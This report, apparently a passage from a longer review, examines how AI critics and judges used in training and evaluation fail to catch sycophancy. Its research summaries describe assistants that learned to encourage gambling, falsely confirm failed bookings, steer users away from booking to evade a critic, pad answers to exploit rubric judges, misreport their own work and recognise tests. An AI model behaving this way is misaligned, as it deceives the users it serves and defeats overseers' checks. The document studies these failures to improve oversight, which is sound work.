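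Writing many drafts at once and letting the model choose one doesn't seem to be a good substitute. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models write 16 answers to each false mathematical statement, then selected one by the model's stated confidence. The best version of this method reduced sycophancy by only 6.4%.

### Which rate each kind of critic affects

None of these studies compares a directly trained critic with a rule-based one, so their likely effects must be inferred. A rule-based critic probably affects the repair rate more, because a broad rule can cover mistakes that nobody has labelled, such as the missing courier. But stricter wording would probably also make the critic object to sound answers more often.

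Experiments on self-correction show a similar trade-off. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, asked Llama 3 8B to answer questions twice. It kept 91% of its right answers and repaired 29% of its wrong ones. When prompted to look for errors, it repaired 49% but kept only 68%. When prompted to be confident, it kept 96% but repaired only 15%. Training on examples of both right and wrong first answers improved both rates.

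A directly trained critic is likely to spoil fewer sound answers than a rule-based one, because its training data can include many answers that it should leave alone. But it would probably repair fewer answers when the fault was unlike its examples. A developer could combine the two by having a rule-based critic write objections and a trained classifier select which ones reach the answering model.

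## Experiments in which a model is trained against a critic

Training a model on a critic's verdicts teaches it the critic's mistakes, whereas a mistake the critic makes at run time affects only the answer being checked. If the critic gives slightly too much credit for a warm tone, the model will produce more warm answers, and the critic will reward those in the next round of training. This can happen even when the critic is fairly accurate, as long as it keeps making the same mistake.

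### Why training finds a critic's errors

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the score from a judge model as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A critic is biased if it consistently gives higher scores for something other than quality, such as length or flattery. Noise is random error in the scores. Over many training steps the noise mostly cancels out, because a feature that was scored too high by chance won't keep being scored too high. Bias persists, so training increases the favored feature along with quality.

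A small calculation shows how much of each a developer gets. Suppose the assistant writes 16 answers to the founder and the critic picks the one with the highest score. Quality and bias follow independent bell curves with a mean of zero. Quality has a variance of 1, bias has a variance of 0.25, and we can leave out noise. The score then has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 1.766 × 1.118 = 1.97. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance, and therefore for 80% of the expected gain:

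expected quality = 0.8 × 1.97 ≈ 1.58

expected bias = 0.2 × 1.97 ≈ 0.39

The critic overrates the chosen answer by 0.39, but the answer is still much better than average, so a biased critic is worth using in this case.

Flattery can violate the assumption that bias and quality are independent, because hiding the courier cost makes an answer worse and may also raise the critic's score. Suppose each unit of flattery lowers quality by 1 and raises bias by 2, so the score rises by 1. If flattery has a variance of 1 and the answer's other merits have a variance of 0.25, the winning answer again scores about 1.97, so a developer who looked only at the scores could not tell this case from the previous one. But the winning answer contains 1.58 more units of flattery than average, which lowers its quality by 1.58, and its other merits make up only 0.39 of that. The founder gets an answer about 1.2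 points worse than one picked at random.

Training can go further than picking from 16 answers because the model can learn to write answers it would almost never have written before. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first systematically measured the result of such training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rubric Dropout*, a model's true quality rose at first as it trained against a learned reward model, then declined. The critics in the 2022 study were trained directly, while later experiments have tested critics that follow written instructions.

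### Training on approval from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an assistant is trained on its users' approval, and whether a critic can prevent the damage. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with prior safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on both groups, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

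There were four kinds of conversation, and in each the simulated users rewarded something that was bad for them.

| Conversation | What users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking tickets, hotels or restaurants | Not hearing about errors, although the booking tool always failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage it |
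| Advice about trying something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement with their ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour became common within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to Llama.

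Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their gambling, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them and encouraged their habits, while treating almost everyone else appropriately. It relied on notes about each user's character, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the assistant learned to use even that.

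Harm this selective is hard for a critic to find afterwards. The example critic whose precision was 20% when 3% of answers were sycophantic would have a precision of only 14% if 2% were. Public benchmarks were also unreliable at detecting the harm. On the two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark tested, training often left the scores unchanged even when every user rewarded harm, and it made no difference when only 2% of users did. Yet the behaviour could spread to tasks outside the training. A model trained on advice about risks also lied about bookings.

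The researchers also mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the problem was under control.

### Four critics with a veto

Williams and colleagues then had a critic, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before the assistant trained on them. They tried four versions:

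- **Generic.** The critic decided whether the assistant's answers were harmful, problematic and inappropriate. If so, the researchers left the conversation out of the training data.
- **Constitution.** The critic made the same decision using a long list of written principles, including honesty and respect for the user's independence.
- **Five-point.** The critic rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers left out any conversation rated above 2.
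- **Negative training.** The critic had the generic instructions, but the assistant trained on the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do.

The critics often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. The constitution gave no clear advantage over the generic instructions, although it contained far more guidance. The benefits of the five-point scale and of negative training didn't seem to be additive.

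The booking task had the most worrying result. Without a critic, the assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When trained with a critic, it stopped lying but learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Someone who drops the plan never finds out that the booking failed, so the new behaviour was harder for travellers to catch than the lie, which they would discover on arriving without a ticket.

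Unlike the users, the critic had access to the failed booking, and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. The constitution also prohibited misleading answers and manipulative activities, which covers the question about the weather in general terms. The critic still often missed this kind of steering.

The experimental set-up may have made this way of getting past the critic easier to learn. In the paper's example, the booking tool's error message ended with an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. Not suggesting a purchase is different from arguing against it, but the instruction does point in that direction.

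In the therapy and political conversations, the critic failed for a different reason. It removed most of the openly harmful conversations, and the ones it let through were much milder, but the assistant trained on them still consistently produced harmful answers. With the lunch plan, a critic might veto "resign tomorrow" but allow "your instincts are excellent". If founders reward the second answer most, the assistant learns that encouragement earns approval, and it has no training examples of where encouragement should stop. Three of the four versions discarded the vetoed conversations, so the assistant was never penalised for them.

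Reading the assistant's private reasoning might not help a critic much either. When the researchers let a trained assistant reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. A critic that believed this reasoning could be more lenient than one that read only the answer.

All four critics were the same model with different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a directly trained critic would have done better. A classifier trained on false booking confirmations would probably also have missed the question about the weather, since it contains no false confirmation. A developer who noticed the new behaviour could add examples of it and retrain the classifier, but the assistant might then learn another behaviour that the classifier misses. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger critic might have recognised the steering.

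### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

The critics in those experiments only filtered the training data, but in rubric-based training the critic supplies the whole reward. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a judge model marks each one as met or not met. The reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways training a model against a rubric can go wrong. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. They studied medical and science questions rather than sycophancy, but a critic that flags flattery could have both problems.

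In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the results but did not influence the training. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how much of the credit the training judge had just started giving on individual criteria was rejected by all three panel models.

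| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New medical credit rejected | New science credit rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% in medicine, 75.8% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% in both | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training, the panel rejected about two thirds of the new credit the weak judge gave in medicine. The judge's 82.9% covers all criteria, while this rejection rate covers only those where the model had just gained credit. Training concentrates on those criteria, so a test on fixed answers can make a critic look much safer than it will be as a source of rewards. The pattern was the same with larger answering models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

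The difference also showed up on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last check.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied a required point without stating it, or when it covered the right topic without making the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same. Suppose a rubric for the founder's plan requires an answer to "state the delivery cost and explain that it makes every meal unprofitable". A lenient judge might accept a reminder to budget for delivery, and training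 would then favour that reminder over a warning that every meal is unprofitable.

### What the rubric leaves out

The stronger judge helped much less with the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the original model with answers from the model trained under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

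On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The model had learned to include more of what the rubrics asked for, along with more false claims and padding.

In a sample of 500 questions, about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and these are poor measures of whether the answer is sound. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are correct or penalise unwanted content. During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the correctness and penalty criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This suggests that the imbalance caused the decline in quality, but the researchers didn't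 test a better-balanced rubric.

Answer quality still fell less with the stronger judge. When the panel scored answers without rubrics, the overall quality of medical answers fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. These comparisons need some caution because the panel consists of models that could miss the same flaws as the training judges, and the researchers trained only one model for each main combination of judge and subject.

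Most rules against flattery are of the neglected kind, because they forbid unearned praise or require a claim to be true. The answer about napkins passed the four rules for the lunch plan, so a model trained against those rules could learn to mention a trivial missing cost in every assessment.

### Planting a bias in the judge

It is hard to study how a model exploits a judge's biases when nobody knows what they are. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a known bias to an ordinary judge:

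reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × *b*

Here *b* is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. In separate runs, the feature was certain words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, or the model's praise of its own answer. The researchers mention sycophancy as a known bias of judge models, but they didn't use it as one of the features. Blessings and self-praise are the closest of the four to sycophancy, though neither requires the model to agree with the user.

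A model with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. This could leave the model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, training with the ordinary judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but adding the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Exploitation of the bonus began between step 68 and step 478. It generally began sooner for features that already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took longest on both tasks. The researchers suggest that when a feature appears in successful answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers successful, even before the model starts to exploit the bonus.

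If flattery works the same way, a model could learn it early in training. The tactful answer to the founder praises her menu before explaining the loss, so rewarding that answer also rewards some praise. This is a guess based on six runs with artificial biases, but a developer could check it before training by measuring how often praise appears in good and bad answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to instilling sycophancy with their judges for values such as supportiveness, but they don't claim that all such values, or all training on AI feedback, will make a model sycophantic.

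### Detecting exploitation during training

A score can rise because the answers are improving or because the model is exploiting the critic. To tell which, Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs. These contained the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but no information about the planted bias. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed an explanation for what had changed and searched for the point where the change began.

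The best version found the exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of one run where it was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six. A single blessing at the end of an answer looks harmless, and the problem only becomes clear when blessings appear across many answers. The same is probably true of praise for founders' instincts. But sycophancy also depends on what each user wants to hear, so an agent looking for one repeated phrase could miss an assistant that flatters each user differently.

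Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with a rubric in view, then calculated the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. If the answers are almost as probable without it, the model has learned to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, this measure and the panel's scores both stopped improving around the middle of training, while the training judge's scores kept rising. Across the four main runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97.

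The measure costs much less than a panel of frontier models, but it probably can't detect omissions in a rubric, because its comparison answers come from the same rubric. For example, if the rubric doesn't mention the courier, a model could follow it perfectly and still mislead the founder.

### Stronger judges and independent judges

The clearest evidence supports replacing a weak judge with a strong one. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, this greatly reduced undeserved credit and stopped it from growing during training. A strong judge costs more because it has to read every training answer, and it only partly makes up for gaps in the rubric. Developers can also screen a judge before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) find in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that screening works best when developers consider the answering model's existing habits as well as the judge's errors.

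A cheaper option is to train with a weak judge and check the results occasionally with a better one. Yang and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded a separate set of answers. For the largest model, the medical scores Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same answers rose to 72%, so a developer who saw only those scores would have kept training.

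The independent judge, Claude, can be useful even if it makes mistakes. If it were always too strict by the same amount, its whole curve would be lower, but it wouldn't fall while the other curve rose. However, its errors could change as the answers change, so the researchers also checked which criteria caused the disagreement. They found a shift towards answers that followed templates.

The second judge's scores have to be kept out of training, because a model rewarded for Claude's scores can learn to exploit Claude too. Choosing among hundreds of saved models by Claude's scores would have a milder form of the same effect, as in the best-of-16 example.

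For sycophancy, a developer might train a model against a rule-based critic and check it with a critic trained on examples, or the reverse. The two critics would probably make different mistakes, so a model that learned to satisfy one would be less likely to satisfy the other by accident. None of these experiments tested this, and both critics could still fail if neither had learned to detect costs that an answer leaves out.

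### Changing what the critic rewards

Yang and colleagues also tried to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, they ignored a random selection of its criteria, using the same selection for all answers to a given question. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then doesn't help when that criterion is ignored, whereas a better answer should score well on most selections. The table gives the independent judge's scores for their largest model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

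| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring half the criteria improved the late scores by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but the peak scores changed much less. A developer who has an independent judge and stops training at the peak would therefore gain little from this method. It slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the model lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 for the ordinary rubric.

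Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward reassurance and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored together only 12.5% of the time. Keeping or ignoring them as a group raises this to 50%, and grouping similar criteria improved the results for every model size. But if only one criterion penalises flattery, ignoring it half the time could let flattering answers win at those steps. Applying such a criterion at every step might be safer, although the researchers didn't test this.

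They tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most. It did worse than the ordinary rubric, possibly because it put the most weight on the criteria the model was learning to exploit. This is a reason for caution about the rule adapter, which favours rules on which two answers differ widely. The comparison is loose, because Li and colleagues used those rules to label training data for a reward model.

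### Adding rules as new exploits appear

A developer can also update the critic while the model trains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a method that combines an ordinary reward model with a growing set of written penalties. A separate language model looks for signs of exploitation in the answers that training is currently reinforcing and describes each pattern as a behaviour to penalise. A judge then checks later answers for those behaviours.

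If an assistant started mentioning napkins in every business plan, the language model might detect this and add a penalty. The method still depends on the model detecting the exploit. In the booking experiment, the critic read the conversations in which the assistant steered people away from booking, but often did not flag them.

Rules for faults that are easy to recognise have worked better. For example, OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards reduced needless refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties for specific faults or updating rubrics during training, but leave both for future work. For flattery, the penalty would need to cover misleading omissions as well as praise, or training could replace one with the other.

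A critic trained on examples takes longer to update than one that applies written rules, because it needs new labels and retraining. By the time it is ready, the model being trained against it may have learned a different exploit.

Each revision also needs a test on answers the developer didn't use to write it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge for software projects. Its developers adjusted its instructions on 15 examples until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but it matched only 51.9% of the labels on the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge matched the human labels on 12 of those 15 and on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

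## Records from assistants in public use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward for user approval that probably led to bad behavior in a public product, as similar rewards had in experiments with simulated users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI trained it with several rewards at once, based on whether its answers were correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's written standard for how its models should behave. The assistant's character depends on how much weight each reward gets.

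The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of its users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that are harmless alone can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary reward scores the tactful answer about the lunch plan 1 point higher than the flattering one, and two changes each move the total 0.6 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the tactful answer ahead by 0.4, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

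The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour, had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model and comparing their reactions with other users', and the small group seemed to like the new model.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it hadn't told the testers to look for it, and its launch checks didn't include a test for it. The company decided that users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease.

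The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences and usage, and the clicks were also part of the new reward. A founder who hears that her margins are strong will probably click thumbs-up in training and in the test. OpenAI already had a written rule discouraging sycophancy in its Model Spec, but none of its launch tests measured whether the new model followed it.

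OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before a conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It later promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment.

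The thumbs-up reward is a likely cause, but OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and doesn't compare the update with a version trained without that reward. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so the model's recovery doesn't show which mattered most. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

### GPT-5 and the sycophancy score

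OpenAI had found that system prompts affect answers less than training does, so it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, against sycophancy directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed conversations (lower is better) | Change in prevalence among real users |
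|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | −69% (free), −75% (paid) |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | – |

The comparison is with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn, so an unusually bad baseline doesn't explain the improvement. The figures for real users come from a random sample of answers in early A/B tests, and OpenAI calls them preliminary.

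This is a large improvement, but it can't help a developer choose between a directly trained critic and a rule-based one, because OpenAI doesn't disclose with these results which kind of scorer it used or whether it combined the two. It also doesn't report how often the scorer agreed with people. OpenAI gives more detail about the critic it used to find factual errors, a language model with web access. People agreed with that critic on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements, they found the critic tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

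OpenAI also doesn't disclose whether the scorer that supplied the reward produced the test results. If it did, some of the improvement could come from GPT-5 learning what the scorer flags. For example, if the scorer reacted mainly to gushing adjectives, GPT-5 would learn to drop them, and the measured rate would fall even if answers still left out the courier's price. Using real conversations wouldn't solve this problem, because the same scorer would still be rating them.

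If the scorer was independent of training, the size of the fall gives a rough idea of its accuracy, because a critic keeps raising false flags after a model stops flattering. For example, if 3% of answers are sycophantic, a critic that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers would flag 12.1% of all answers. If the sycophancy disappeared, it would still flag 10%, a fall of only 17%. A measured fall of 69% is therefore possible only if false flags made up at most 31% of the original flags, which means the scorer's precision on GPT-4o's answers was at least 69%.

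This calculation assumes that the scorer had the same rate of false flags for both models. A model trained against the scorer could have learned to avoid false flags as well as correct ones, and the fall would then be much weaker evidence.

OpenAI also reports only the relative change, a 69% fall. That would leave 2.8% of answers sycophantic if GPT-4o had started at 9%, the rate Anthropic found in requests to Claude for personal guidance, but 0.3% if it had started at 1%. The A/B test provides a control group for the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but it can't isolate the effect of the sycophancy reward because the two models differ in many other ways. To measure that effect, OpenAI would need to compare GPT-5 with a version trained without the reward.

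### Graders and clinicians

OpenAI has disclosed more about how it judges conversations with people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model, as updated on 3 October 2025, with the August version. One new test covers emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Another covers signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, where a sycophantic answer might confirm a false belief.

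In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can do this.

Language models graded the answers under OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), adds that the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers and used them to teach the model and track its performance. The graders therefore seem to be at least partly rule-based, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it trained them. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach.

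Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 answers. The table shows how much the share of undesired answers fell according to each method. The first column is calculated from OpenAI's published pass rates.

| Subject | Model graders, compared with August GPT-5 | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Estimate for real traffic, compared with August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 90% | 39% | 65% |
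| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | 42% | 80% |

Both the graders and the clinicians found a clear improvement, but in two of the three subjects the graders' figure is more than twice the clinicians'. This gap doesn't prove that the graders were too generous, because they compared the new model with a different predecessor than the clinicians did and may have judged different conversations. OpenAI had also built the graders' tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which left a lot of room for improvement.

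A less comforting explanation is that the model may have learned the graders' standard better than the clinicians', because OpenAI taught it from the same guides it used to measure progress. OpenAI could test this by having graders and clinicians judge the same answers, but it hasn't published how often they agree.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers. By chance, they would agree on 50% if each judged half the answers undesirable, or 62.5% if each judged a quarter undesirable. As with sycophancy, one expert's labels are therefore a poor basis for training a critic.

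Conversations like these are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a detector that caught 90% of such messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would flag about 3 messages correctly and 100 wrongly in every 10,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and that small changes in method can greatly alter its estimates.

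OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If the 2025 estimate still holds, about 1.5 million of them show signs of this attachment each week.

### What OpenAI measured in 2026

OpenAI now tests how its models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in long conversations with simulated users who react to each answer. It measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, did better on all three subjects than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

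This method suits testing for sycophancy, because a model that mentions the courier in its first answer may back down after the founder objects three times. But none of the headings in the card's first nine sections mentions sycophancy, which had its own section in the GPT-5 card. OpenAI may still measure it or include it under another heading. Readers can't make up for this by comparing scores between cards, because OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time.

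Among published measures, deception about a model's own work is the closest to manipulation. In coding tasks designed to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims in its final report four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was missing, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These tests have an advantage over tests of flattery because the developer knows what the model did and can compare it with the report.

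Progress hasn't been steady. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Leaving out the courier is the same kind of fault, although the founder, not the model, made the lunch plan.

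OpenAI also corrects for one known way to exploit a critic. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test graded with rubrics, longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. Warmth would be harder to correct for than length, because a developer would need another critic to measure it.

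### Automated audits at Anthropic

Anthropic measures sycophancy with what it calls an automated behavioural audit. One model plays the user, and another acts as a rule-based critic, scoring the conversation against written descriptions of behaviour. The Claude 4.5 models, from late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. In one system card, Anthropic also compared Claude with other companies' models using Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, and separately tested sycophancy on prompts provided by users.

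Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had the best overall audit results of any of the company's models, with particularly high scores for following Claude's constitution. A model can do well overall and still be weak in one area, so this isn't evidence that Opus 5 flatters less. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the new model's results on user wellbeing, bias and other standard safety tests as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5.

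Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations, which are organised, covert attempts to sway public opinion. Anthropic also tested how well a version with less safety training could plan and run one. These tests concern people who want Claude's help to manipulate others. A good result wouldn't show that an assistant treats its own users fairly, because it could refuse every such request and still manipulate a user, for example by frightening a founder into hiring an accountant.

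For one of these assessments, Anthropic used reports from people who tried a model before its release, automated monitoring of internal use, and a review by Claude. Such a review may catch inconsistencies, but a model could have the same blind spots as the company that trained it, and readers have no independent standard to check the review against.

### Tests by outsiders

Cheng and colleagues measured how approving answers affect people and also compared 11 models with a human baseline. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Google's Gemini. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side in 51% of cases on average.

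A human baseline makes the results easier to interpret, because readers can't tell from a score of 0.052 alone whether GPT-5 flatters more than a friend would. But these averages don't show how GPT-5 compares with GPT-4o, so they can't be used to check the improvement that OpenAI reported.

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an independent test of how models respond to people in a mental health crisis. The test simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. These findings support the direction of OpenAI's results but don't confirm their exact size.

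OpenAI and Anthropic also shared anonymised information with Transluce about how people use their assistants, which made the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the developer versions that outsiders usually test. Most outsiders lack this help, and an auditor without such access might test a model that behaves differently from the one the founder uses.

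### Models that recognise a test

Testing with simulated users is useful only if the model treats them like real ones. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognises tests, and according to the card passage quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this. A model that recognised a test of flattery could answer honestly during it and still flatter the founder.

Measurements on real conversations are less exposed to this problem, but they come after at least some users have received the answers. OpenAI has partly addressed this delay for disallowed content. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it estimated how often the model would produce such content, using requests that resembled real traffic and had identifying details removed. In the card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI cautions that real use changes over time and that it can't fully reconstruct each conversation's context, but its earlier research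 had successfully predicted whether a new model would cause very large increases in such content.

A developer could estimate sycophancy in the same way, as long as people read some of the flagged answers. On a separate test in the GPT-5.5 card, a score of 0.868 for hateful content looked like a decline. OpenAI investigated and found that the grader had marked down translations of hateful text, which the company's policies allow.
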